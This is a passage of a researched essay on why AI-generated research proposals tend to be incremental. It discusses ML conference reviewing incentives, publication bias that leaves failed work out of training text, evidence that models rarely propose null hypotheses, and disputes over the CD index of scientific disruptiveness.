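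If information theory and a routine benchmark paper are both combinations of existing ideas, knowing that a proposal is a combination doesn't help us judge its value. A defence of recombination therefore needs evidence that models choose good combinations, or that they can test enough of them to find the good ones.

Raffel hopes that cheap testing will let researchers attempt more ambitious work. He says that Gemini Flash 3, a Google model, took fifteen minutes and less than a dollar to finish experiments that would have taken him or a student a day or two. If agents make projects cheap and run many in parallel, researchers could abandon those with middling results, and the field could expect a larger contribution from each paper. Raffel doesn't expect this soon. He thinks conferences will first receive a flood of mediocre submissions. In his worst case, people use models to mass-produce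 such papers for citations.

Raffel's hope depends on which projects are chosen, as some invented numbers illustrate. If 5% of projects lead to a major result, a researcher who completes one project a year has a 5% chance of a major result that year, and one who completes ten has a 40% chance. But if agents also choose the projects, and choose so timidly that only 0.5% lead to a major result, completing ten gives a chance of about 5%, the same as completing one did before. Raffel's proposal works best if people keep choosing the questions, or if the inheritance view is wrong.

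### Where the views disagree

The inheritance view and its rivals give different answers to several factual questions.

1. **Do reviewers and employers favour modest benchmark gains?** The inheritance view needs such papers to be common. If they are a minority, imitation alone would produce a more varied set of proposals.
2. **Does a base model propose a wider range of research than its post-trained version?** A large difference would shift the blame from the papers to later training.
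3. **Do AI proposals contain more of the most common type of paper than the literature does?** The strong form of the inheritance view predicts that they do. An excess of some other type would point to the request or to post-training.
4. **Does the same model become more ambitious when the request, score or budget changes?** Those who blame prompts and tasks expect a large change, while the inheritance view expects the habits of the literature to persist.
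5. **Do AI proposals stay closer to earlier work than human papers do?** If human papers are equally close, nearness to earlier work is no special defect of the models.
6. **Do important advances usually begin as small changes or combinations?** The history of landmark papers, and of how disruptive science has been, bears on whether incremental proposals are a problem at all.
7. **Can a model trained by imitation do better than the people it imitates?** Sutskever and Yudkowsky argue that nothing in the training objective prevents it. The inheritance view requires that, for research proposals, it seldom happens in practice.
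8. **Can models recognise the best of their own ideas?** If they can, generating many proposals could overcome a timid first attempt. If they can't, someone else has to do the choosing.

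## What machine learning reviewing and careers reward

The inheritance view assumes that much of the machine learning literature consists of papers reporting small benchmark gains. There appears to be no good census to confirm this. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the most prestigious being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and conferences usually sort papers by topic. A paper on reinforcement learning would get the same topic label whether it proposed a method, explained why an old one fails or supplied new data.

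NeurIPS came closer to a count in 2026, when it began asking main-track authors to choose a contribution type. NeurIPS (2026) offered five: theory, work designed for a specific real-world use, bold ideas too large to validate in one paper, negative results, and a "general" type that it expected most authors to choose. Even a published tally of these choices would not show how many papers report a small gain on an existing benchmark, because the general type also includes other kinds of work. NeurIPS's own examples of general papers include *Segment Anything*, which introduced a model and a dataset for separating the objects in an image, and *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an experimental study of small networks inside larger ones.

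A proper survey would sample accepted papers at random and have two people independently record each paper's main contribution, whether its authors report a best score, and how the gain compares with the ordinary variation between runs.

### What authors of influential papers emphasise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful study of what authors emphasise, though it covers older papers. The researchers took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that its authors presented as desirable.

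| Quality | Share of papers whose authors appealed to it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

At least 61 of the 100 papers presented their work as new, as an extension of earlier work, and as an improvement in performance, since only 23 lacked an appeal to novelty, 12 to past work and 4 to performance. Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any need of society.

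These figures support the premise less strongly than they appear to. A single sentence was enough to count a paper under performance, so a paper that opened a new line of research would be counted there if it also reported good results. The annotators did not record the size of any gain. Their work also required a good deal of judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on a paper's values after correction for chance.

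Highly cited papers are also not typical. Birhane and colleagues chose them deliberately, because influential papers both reflect and shape what a field values. The average accepted paper might appeal to performance just as often and have much less to offer, but this sample can't show that. Influential papers probably have an outsized effect on what a language model learns, because later authors describe them repeatedly.

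### How a score becomes a quick test

Several researchers attribute the appeal of benchmark gains to reviewers' working conditions. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR's 2026 conference received 19,525 submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each (ICLR, 2026). They had about three weeks to write them, alongside their own research.

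The number of reviewers has also grown. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, slightly more than one per submission, so the main shortage seems to be of reviewers who know the subject and have a reason to be thorough. Conferences fill the gap by requiring authors to review. In 2026, ICML required this of anyone with four or more submissions unless they qualified for an exemption.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, point out that reviewers face few consequences for careless work and get little credit for careful work. They also find that about 17% of the top 20 research keywords at one major AI conference change each year, which makes it hard even for specialists to keep up.

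A reviewer short of time or knowledge can check in a minute whether a new method has the highest number in the results table. Judging whether the question was worth asking takes much longer. Raffel (2026), in *Throwback Thursday*, says overloaded reviewers use bad shortcuts, such as asking "Does this paper get SoTA?" (state of the art) or whether the algorithm looks fancy enough.

Some computational linguists put more of the blame for "chasing the state of the art", by which they mean publishing a best score that adds little of lasting value, on how conferences match papers with reviewers. When software assigns the papers, they argue, authors can't count on a reviewer who understands the area or is sympathetic to the approach, so they need an argument that will persuade any reviewer, such as a top score. These critics accept benchmarks in principle and credit earlier government programmes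 with using them to serve long-term goals. But they think established researchers now do less to set the agenda, so a student who needs a paper at the next conference looks through public lists of benchmarks for a project likely to succeed.

### Why careers favour more papers

Raffel wrote his essay in 2021, after a round of rejections, and still agreed with most of it when he posted it five years later. He describes graduate admissions committees that choose students based on their previously accepted papers, and a widely used ranking of computer science departments that counts only accepted papers. When he worked at Google Brain, a Google research group, its leaders sent an email after each conference's decisions celebrating the number of papers accepted. Kim and colleagues write that researchers often need to publish frequently at top conferences to win and keep funding.

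Acceptance is partly a matter of luck. NeurIPS once had two committees review the same submissions, and they often disagreed. Raffel's preferred explanation is that any competent committee would reject the clearly bad papers and accept the outstanding ones, but that decisions on the "messy middle" are close to random. A researcher who wants many acceptances therefore has an incentive to write many middling papers and resubmit each until it is accepted.

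A made-up example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a researcher can spend two years on either one outstanding paper that is certain to be accepted or six middling papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance per submission, which is about the overall rate at NeurIPS in 2025. If the researcher submits each middling paper up to four times, its chance of eventual acceptance is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The six papers bring about four acceptances on average, compared with one for the outstanding paper. The resubmissions also add to the reviewers' load, which makes quick tests more tempting.

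This incentive favours any project that a team can finish quickly and reliably, so it would reward a series of small analyses or datasets too. Benchmark gains also pass the reviewer's quick test, which may be why researchers usually choose them.

It is uncertain how much of the literature this explains. Raffel says that faculty hiring committees also consider letters of recommendation, citations and the quality of the papers, and he has hired students who had never been first author on a paper. He also attributes much of the growth in submissions to the field's popularity.

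### What reviewers praise

Reviewers' comments suggest that they care a great deal about originality. In *Demystifying perception and decision-making in peer review*, Zhang, Yuan and Jiang (2025) analysed about 114,000 reviews of 30,440 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2013 and 2024. They trained one language model to pick out the sentences that evaluate a paper and another to score each sentence from −1 (critical) to 1 (favourable) on seven qualities. They then added up the scores in each review and estimated how the reviewer's rating of the paper, from 0 to 10, varied with each quality when the others stayed the same.

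They then did the same for the chairs, who make the final decision. They held the average reviewer rating fixed, so the estimates show what the comments add beyond the ratings. The table gives the estimates as odds, the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection.

| Quality | Reviewer's rating, per point of praise | Odds of acceptance, per point of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | +0.37 | × 1.12 |
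| Motivation | +0.24 | no clear effect |
| Soundness | +0.21 | × 1.20 |
| Substance | +0.21 | × 1.21 |
| Meaningful comparison | +0.17 | no clear effect |
| Clarity | +0.16 | no clear effect |
| Replicability | +0.10 | no clear effect |

Originality had the strongest link with reviewers' ratings by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that chairs give substance and soundness more weight than originality, but the uncertainty ranges for all three overlap, so their order could easily be different. The average rating mattered far more to the chairs than any of the comments. One extra point in that average multiplied the odds of acceptance by 16.6, so reviewers' views on originality still influenced the chairs' decisions through the ratings.

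This doesn't fit well with the idea that reviewers care only about the top score. But the study did not measure whether a paper beat the best published result, and a complaint that another method performs better could fall under soundness, substance or meaningful comparison. Also, the seven qualities, the reviewer's confidence and the reviewer's number of requests together accounted for only 27% of the variation in ratings.

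The comments also may not give reviewers' real reasons. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for some other reason can always write that it lacks novelty, which takes even less effort than checking the results table. And praise for originality doesn't show how far a paper departs from earlier work, because a reviewer may sincerely regard a new component in a standard model as original.

### What the 2026 instructions ask for

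None of the three conferences told its reviewers in 2026 that a paper needs a best score.

| Conference | Best scores | Originality and new knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Missing the state of the art is not by itself a reason to reject | Papers should add new, relevant knowledge, whether empirical, theoretical or useful to practitioners |
| NeurIPS | Theory papers need not outperform leading methods; for general papers, doing a difficult task better than earlier work is one sign of significance among several | New insight into existing methods is as valuable as a new method |
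| ICML | The review form does not ask for one; modest improvements may be significant if they are useful or open new directions | May come from a creative combination of existing ideas, a real-world application or a theory with fewer restrictive assumptions |

Some details of ICLR's guide still favour familiar kinds of work. The guide includes two reviews from earlier conferences as examples of good reviewing. The favourable one mentions that the new algorithm performs better and asks for more performance graphs. The unfavourable one objects that most of the results are not statistically significant and that a standard method did better on the video game Pong, but its main complaints are that the paper never shows that the problem exists and doesn't justify the solution. ICLR also answers the question about best scores in a list of frequently asked questions, which suggests that some reviewers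 assume a paper needs a best score.

NeurIPS sets a higher bar for significance and originality for negative results and for bold ideas that one paper can't fully validate. A negative result has to contradict a popular belief, and the paper has to analyse it in some depth. NeurIPS evidently wants more of these papers, since it gave them their own categories, and it also encourages analyses of the limitations of existing methods in its call for papers. But authors who mainly want an acceptance have a reason to stay with the general category.

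ICML asks reviewers to judge a paper's soundness separately from its impact, and tells them that a paper with a modest or incremental contribution can still be sound. But for a full "accept", a paper should have high impact on at least one area of AI, or moderate to high impact on several.

Some researchers complain that reviewers don't follow these instructions. In *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop* (2022), the machine learning researcher Christopher Beckham calls rejection for failing to beat the best score "a very common trope". Beckham and Raffel are describing their own experience, and authors are not neutral about reviews of their work. Conference organisers could test this more convincingly by giving two groups of reviewers the same manuscript, with results slightly above the best published score in one version and slightly below it in the other, and comparing the ratings.

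The older reviewing practice matters more than the new rules for what today's models have learned, because most of the papers in their training text went through review before 2026. Even if reviewers follow the new instructions faithfully, the effect will reach models only as later papers enter the training text.

### Small changes presented as new

Reviewers may reward both originality and higher benchmark scores, which can lead authors to present small variations as new. Authors who expect to meet both demands need something new that also improves the score, so neither a careful retuning of an old method nor a strange idea that does not work yet would be enough.

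The easiest way to beat the top score is to add a component to the best current method. The new version starts close to that score, and researchers can name the component and call it their contribution. A very different method would probably start much further behind.

Adding a small component to an existing method is also attractive because chance alone can make it look like an improvement. Suppose repeated runs of the earlier image classifier average 91.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A team tries five new components, none of which has any effect, and runs each version once. If the variation follows a bell curve, each run has an even chance of beating 91.2%, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The best of the five will score about 91.55% on average. The team could publish that component as an improvement without intending to deceive anyone.

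Beckham describes comparisons such as a new method at 95.09% against an old one at 95.01%, with no estimate of uncertainty. He also argues that the demand for novelty makes comparisons less fair, because it gives authors a reason to use their computing budget to tune their own method and neglect the one they compare it with.

This mechanism is plausible, and there is some evidence that reviewers reward each half of it, but how many papers it produces is unknown. Both kinds of reviewer would be even more pleased by a paper with a radically new idea and a large gain. Researchers hold back from attempting one because it takes a long time and may leave them with nothing to publish, so the pressure to be incremental probably comes more from judging researchers by how many papers they get accepted than from what reviewers like.

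If authors routinely describe small changes as new, a model that imitates them could learn both to propose small changes and to describe them as new. It might propose adding one more component to a standard method and call the result a new paradigm. Comparisons of AI proposals with published papers should therefore disregard claims of novelty in both.

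## Failed, abandoned and exploratory work missing from the training text

A lot of research never leads to a submitted paper. Researchers drop an idea after a bad first result, change the question halfway through, or explore something for weeks without finding a claim to test. Papers contain little of this work, so a model that learns about research from them may be wrong about how often researchers try ambitious ideas and how often those ideas succeed.

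### What a finished paper leaves out

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces how eight published ideas in machine learning and language processing developed. In one project, the researchers wanted to teach a program to describe a table in words from only a few hundred examples. They first tried a network that can copy words from its input. It copied the table's values reasonably well, but the text around them was ungrammatical. They concluded that copying is easy to learn from a few examples but fluent writing is not, so they looked for a model that could already write. When they reread the paper behind their first network, they noticed that the network switches between a part that copies and a part that writes. They replaced the writing part with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and kept the rest.

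Someone who saw only the final design might describe it as an old network with GPT-2 added. The failed first version explains why the researchers replaced one part and kept the other. A model would need many examples of this kind of reasoning to learn how to respond to a disappointing result. But Li and Chen point out that papers rarely give the order of events, that only the researchers know their reasons, and that people remember their own reasoning poorly. Dated code and experiment logs can confirm the order of events but not the researchers' reasons.

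In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this loss of failed experiments and rejected hypotheses a "Storytelling Tax". They examined 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Those agents were trying to improve scores on fixed metrics, so the figure is a poor guide to how much human research fails.

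### Two kinds of negative result

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of negative result in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. A novel-method negative result occurs when a new method does not beat the best existing ones on the chosen problems, and an existing-method negative result occurs when an established method does worse than expected, for example in a replication.

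The field regards negative results about existing methods more highly than those about new methods, and some have been very influential. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time, have trouble learning from distant steps because the training signal fades as it travels back through the sequence. That finding led to the long short-term memory network, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed in 1997 to fix the problem. Researchers seldom publish negative results about new methods. Karl and colleagues compare the field to "a reinforcement learning algorithm without negative feedback", because different groups keep trying ideas that others have already found not to work.

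Exploratory work that stopped before anyone compared two methods has no positive or negative result to report, and it may be the least visible kind of research.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several estimates of publication bias. The one closest to this topic comes from McGreivy and Hakim, who reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of the standard methods. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that selection for positive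 results probably explains much of it.

### What readers can and cannot infer from successes

Suppose researchers in a field make 100 incremental attempts and 100 ambitious ones. If 50 incremental and 5 ambitious attempts succeed, and researchers publish only the successes, 91% of the 55 papers will be incremental even though half the attempts were ambitious.

The ratio of incremental to ambitious papers is the ratio of attempts multiplied by the ratio of success rates. Here it is 1 × 10 = 10. Readers know only the product, and very different fields could produce it:

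| Incremental attempts and success rate | Ambitious attempts and success rate | Papers of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at 50% | 100 at 5% | 50 and 5 |
| 500 at 10% | 50 at 10% | 50 and 5 |
| 1,000 at 5% | 10 at 50% | 50 and 5 |

An ambitious attempt is the better bet in the first field only if an ambitious success is worth more than ten times an incremental one, but in the third field it is the better bet even if the two are worth the same. A model trained on every paper in these fields could not identify which field it was in, so it could not determine how ambitious its proposals should be.

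Publication bias could lead a model to propose too little ambitious work and to be too confident that its proposals will succeed. A model that copies the published mix would propose ambitious work 9% of the time, although researchers in the first field attempt it half the time. A model that estimates success rates from papers would find only successes, and would overestimate the chances of ambitious ideas far more than those of incremental ones. The overconfidence that Sawhney and Sellke noticed in mathematics fits this second error.

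If researchers in the first field published a tenth of their failures, readers would see 55 incremental papers and 14 or 15 ambitious ones, and the incremental share would fall from 91% to 79%. But readers would also learn that most ambitious attempts fail, which might discourage them from trying one. So adding failures to the training text would not necessarily lead a model to propose more ambitious research.

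Lee predicts that models overestimate success and proposes testing this by asking them to forecast the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was known when each trial began. Lee does not run the experiment in the essay.

### How rarely models predict no effect

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest relevant body of evidence. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each preprint's hypotheses, the puzzle they addressed and the background to that puzzle. The researchers then gave 26 models the puzzle and background, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the preprint had contained.

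They then looked for null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, and counted only those that a researcher would expect to be true. For example, they would count a prediction that bilingualism makes no difference to certain mental skills once family income and status are held constant, but not the formal statement of "no difference" that a statistical test is designed to reject.

Researchers proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of the papers. Every model did so less often, nearly all of them in fewer than 0.4% of cases. For 90.6% of the papers with a null hypothesis, none of the 26 models proposed one. Giving a model the paper's introduction or letting it search the web did not close the gap. The gap also appeared in 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint version, where about 1.0% of the human hypotheses and at most 0.35% of any model's were null.

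The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have predicted no effect because early results had already shown none. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the human authors had preliminary results and experience that the models lacked. Predicting no effect is also not necessarily ambitious, because a null hypothesis can be a routine check as well as a way to overturn a theory.

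Still, the models appear to have made a rare type of proposal rarer, as the strong form of the inheritance view predicts. Not every uncommon type becomes rarer, since connections were overrepresented in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Nor did the models in the null-hypothesis study generally lack variety. Those that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the human ones, though the other models' hypotheses were more alike.

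Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one cause. It could explain why null hypotheses are rare in the training text, but a model that copied the proportions in papers like these would still propose them in about 0.8% of cases, so something else must push the rate lower. They also suggest that models lose rare patterns when they compress their training text, or that post-training teaches them to be agreeable.

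Bao and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing three small base models with their post-trained versions on the journal articles. The post-trained Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1% fewer null hypotheses than its base model, the post-trained Ministral-3B proposed 91.0% fewer, and the post-trained OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. They conclude that there is no consistent pattern. That is correct across the three models, but the two large drops are still good evidence that post-training can remove most of a model's null hypotheses, even though the OLMo result shows that it doesn't always do so. If OLMo's rate was at most 0.35%, like those of the main group of models, it proposed nulls for no more than 35 of the 10,000 articles, and the 3% difference would be about one article.

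None of this covers machine learning directly. The researchers excluded arXiv, the main preprint server for computing, because its papers are probably in the models' training data and because most computing and mathematics papers do not test hypotheses in this sense. The nearest equivalent in machine learning might be a proposal to show that a popular component makes no difference. Models may avoid such proposals too, but nobody has counted how often they make them.

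### Who selects among the proposals

In the same study, scientists also rated AI hypotheses based on their own papers. The 5,259 scientists gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings, each scoring one hypothesis on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the scientist's willingness to pursue it. Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on how novel it seemed. People choosing from a model's suggestions could therefore narrow the research further, even if the suggestions were varied.

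Language models did badly as substitutes for these raters. They gave almost everything a score in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 against 6.20 out of 9 for DeepSeek-R1, and 6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Bao and colleagues got better results by training a small model on the scientists' preferences. Its biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel in 69% of pairs. They compare this with how often two conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better (61%), although that is a different task.

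Future training text may contain even fewer null findings. Across almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then fell. The researchers cannot tell whether AI caused the reversal. They ruled out the explanation that AI editing deletes null statements, because the rate of such statements stayed the same when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts.

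### Failures that do leave a record

One reply is that the training text is much larger than the published literature. ICLR publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. Code histories show changes that programmers later undid. Doctoral theses have room for experiments that did not work, and researchers complain on blogs and forums about failed projects. Some well-known papers also report failures. The 2018 report on YOLOv3, a system for detecting objects in images, has a section on failed attempts, and the report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, describes two abandoned approaches.

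The training text includes some records of failed work, such as rejected papers and code histories, but they are less useful than they seem. Researchers who had a paper rejected had usually claimed that their method worked, so a rejection is not a record of a failed experiment. Lee adds that when an experiment does fail, a reader often can't tell whether the method was flawed or the experiment was sound and found no effect. A code history shows what a programmer changed but seldom why. A project that someone dropped after two weeks may leave no text at all.

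The informal record is also scattered and much smaller than the record of successes. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, but its second author has said publicly that he could not reproduce his co-author's results. To find this out, a reader has to piece together comments from several websites. A model's training text may well include those comments, but it includes vastly more text that treats the method as a success. In another case, a critique in the online journal *Distill* received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

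The proposed track would publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers, including by their own authors. Karl and colleagues make eight proposals for bringing failures into the literature. The most radical is a two-stage review in which reviewers first judge the idea and experimental design without seeing the results. They also want winners of machine learning competitions to describe what they tried before their winning solution, as the organisers of a 2022 wildlife image contest encouraged entrants to do.

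Karl and colleagues argue that careful tuning or a convenient choice of datasets can produce a success as easily as a programming error or bad tuning can produce a failure, so reviewers have to check the experiments in both cases. They are answering the common objection that a failure reveals little because the researchers may have made such a mistake.

These reforms would probably improve the literature, but they would not supply the figures missing from the worked example. A critiques track would mainly add results about existing methods. For new methods, Karl and colleagues themselves see little point in publishing a predictable failure, and NeurIPS's new category for negative results applies a similar standard. Estimating how often ambitious projects succeed would require the unsurprising failures too, and those would remain unpublished.

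### Recording how ideas change

A different approach is to record research while it happens. Li and Chen propose the Research Progress Graph, a diagram in which each node is a stage of the project. The eight types of node are the research question, versions of the idea, insights, challenges, literature searches, the literature found, experiment plans and results. Each arrow between nodes has a number for its place in time and a note of the researcher's reasoning. In the table project, an arrow would link the ungrammatical output to the insight that fluent writing was the hard part.

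They compared the format with the records that 35 AI research agents keep. None of the agents stores a change to an idea together with the evidence and reasoning that led to it. Most pass the whole text of an idea to a model, get back a new version and discard the reasons for the change.

In a small blind test, a judge compared 26 pairs of ideas, each containing the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. Reading only the final texts, the judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. This suggests that an idea's final wording does not always show whether experience shaped it, though the untested version might sometimes have been the better idea.

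The eight trajectories all ended in published work, so they add back the detours within successful projects but not the projects that failed or were abandoned. Only one, DeepSeek-R1, includes whole branches that the researchers abandoned. A model trained on such records might learn how to revise an idea after a bad result and still have no way to learn when to give it up.

Automatic recording could capture those projects too. Researchers' conversations with coding agents already show what the researchers asked for and what happened. Liu and colleagues have designed a program that turns these conversations into a structured record, including dead ends. *XScientist* (2026) describes a similar format for work done by agents that keeps discarded branches and failed runs.

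### Has anyone trained a model on failures?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on records of failed research and then measured which research the model chose to pursue, though several have done part of this.

The closest study is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to AI training programs. A separate system ran each idea. Ideas that worked well received a high reward, and ideas whose code failed to run received none. On one task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On another task, two simple ideas grew from 51 of the model's 128 proposals at the start to 119 near the end. One was to swap one standard processing step for another, and the other was to average saved copies of the network.

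Punishing failure led this model to avoid complex ideas, because they were more likely to crash and so less likely to earn a reward. But the model learned only from a score. Explanations of why attempts had failed might have helped it repair complex ideas instead of dropping them.

Other researchers have given models such explanations to read, without training the models on them. Liu and colleagues gave agents records of earlier failures on five research engineering tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents with the records made useful progress sooner on every task, but on two tasks they finished behind agents that had only a conventional paper and code. On one of these two tasks, the agent without the records compressed its input in a way the records didn't mention, while the agent with the records kept to a recommended design. The older Sonnet 4.5 did better with the records on both tasks.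 Records of past failures seem to help most when a model would have few good ideas without them.

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. Agents that consulted a bank of recorded failures before each experiment solved mathematical physics problems that agents without it could not. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of real experiments, both good and bad, from a collection of 2,653. When the model used records from the same kind of task to choose 24 experiments, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger than without the records. They leave training on such records to future work. In all these studies the research question was already fixed, so the failures could affect only how the agents approached it.

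Training on failures has helped a language model in chemistry, though the model was not choosing what to study. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who found that the model predicted the results of reactions more accurately when its training data included failed ones.

The missing experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one on papers alone and the other on an equal amount of text that also included failed and abandoned projects from the same fields. Researchers would ask both for proposals and compare the share that opened new questions. They could also use the paired research directions from Trehan and Chopra. The eight models in that test consistently picked the direction that a project's own authors had recommended in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases, so there is room for training to change their choices.

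Which failures a model is trained on would matter a great deal. The easiest ones to collect today come from agents trying to improve a fixed score, and a model trained on those would mostly learn which small changes don't work. To learn when an ambitious project is worth the risk, a model would need records of ambitious projects that failed, which researchers have had the least reason to keep.

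## Whether science has become less disruptive

Researchers have used citations to measure whether a paper is disruptive, meaning that it replaces earlier work rather than adding to it. They have argued for years about whether disruptive papers have become less common. The inheritance view doesn't depend on the answer. It requires that most of the papers models learn from build on earlier work, which could be true whether or not disruptive papers were more common in 1950.

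### The CD index

The CD index is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how later researchers cite a paper. To calculate it, researchers take the papers published in a set period afterwards, often five years, and count three groups:

- F papers cite the original paper but none of its references.
- B papers cite both the original paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

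CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If six later papers cite only the original, two cite it together with its predecessors and two cite only the predecessors, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. A paper scores 1, or fully disruptive, if all later papers cite it without its predecessors, on the assumption that it made them obsolete. It scores −1, or fully consolidating, if they all cite it together with its predecessors.

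Scores near zero are harder to interpret. If 992 later papers, instead of two, cited only the predecessors, the index would be 4 / 1,000, or 0.004. Researchers would still be citing the paper without its predecessors three times as often as with them, but the index would be close to zero because so many papers cited only the older work.

James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Their double helix replaced earlier proposals, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later biologists had little reason to cite those. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper scores −0.22. They used established theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, and people who used the method kept citing the theorems. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes.

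### The reported decline

In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk found that average disruptiveness scores had fallen steeply in every broad field. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage declines.

| Field | Average at the start | Average in 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
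| Papers in physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents in computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents in drugs and medicine | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The verbs in paper titles also changed. In the earliest decade, verbs such as "produce", "form" and "make" were common. By the last decade, authors had largely replaced them with ones such as "improve", "enhance" and "increase".

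The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant over the same period, while the total grew enormously. If a field publishes 100 highly disruptive papers every year while its total output grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, their share falls from 10% to 1%. The number is what matters for judging whether science still produces breakthroughs, but the share would affect a model that imitates the literature.

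### Papers with missing references

A paper with no recorded references can't have later papers in groups B or R. The formula becomes F / F, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such records produced the decline.

For example, suppose a database lacks the references for 40% of the papers from one year. If each of those papers has been cited and so scores 1, and all the other papers score 0, the average for that year is 0.40. If the database lacks references for only 4% of the papers from a later year, the average falls to 0.04, a 90% drop without any change in the research.

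Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the published charts of the score distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. Excluding them almost eliminated the decline for papers and made the decline for patents much smaller. They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

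They also repeated a test from the 2023 study by shuffling the citations at random while preserving how many each paper made and received. The average score fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it had in the real one. Shuffling can't give references to a paper that has none on record, so those papers kept their perfect scores.

### Older citations and longer reference lists

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026) point out in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* that the 2023 study also ignored all citations to patents from before 1976. One patent issued in 1980 cites 13 earlier ones, all published between 1958 and 1974, but the study counted it as citing none.

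The effect is greatest for patents issued soon after the cut-off, whose inventors mostly cited older work:

| Citations counted | Average in 1980 | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to patents from 1976 onwards | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| To patents of any age | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The missing citations therefore account for 0.30 of the 0.34 fall, or 88%. Macher and colleagues moved the cut-off ten and then twenty years later and found similarly steep declines just after each new date, which is strong evidence that the cut-off causes the pattern. They also corrected for a change in US law that led inventors to cite patent applications as well as granted patents. With both corrections, the number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. But the total number of patents grew several times over, so highly disruptive ones probably still became a smaller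 share.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, attribute the decline in papers' disruption scores to the growth of research. As researchers publish more and cite more, a later paper becomes more likely to share a reference by chance with the paper it cites. Suppose a later paper that cites the original has a 5% chance of also citing any given reference of the original, independently of the others. If the original has 10 references, the chance of citing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If it has 40 references, the chance is 87%. Leaving group R aside, the expected score falls from about 0.2 to −0.74, although the length of a paper's reference list doesn't measure its originality.

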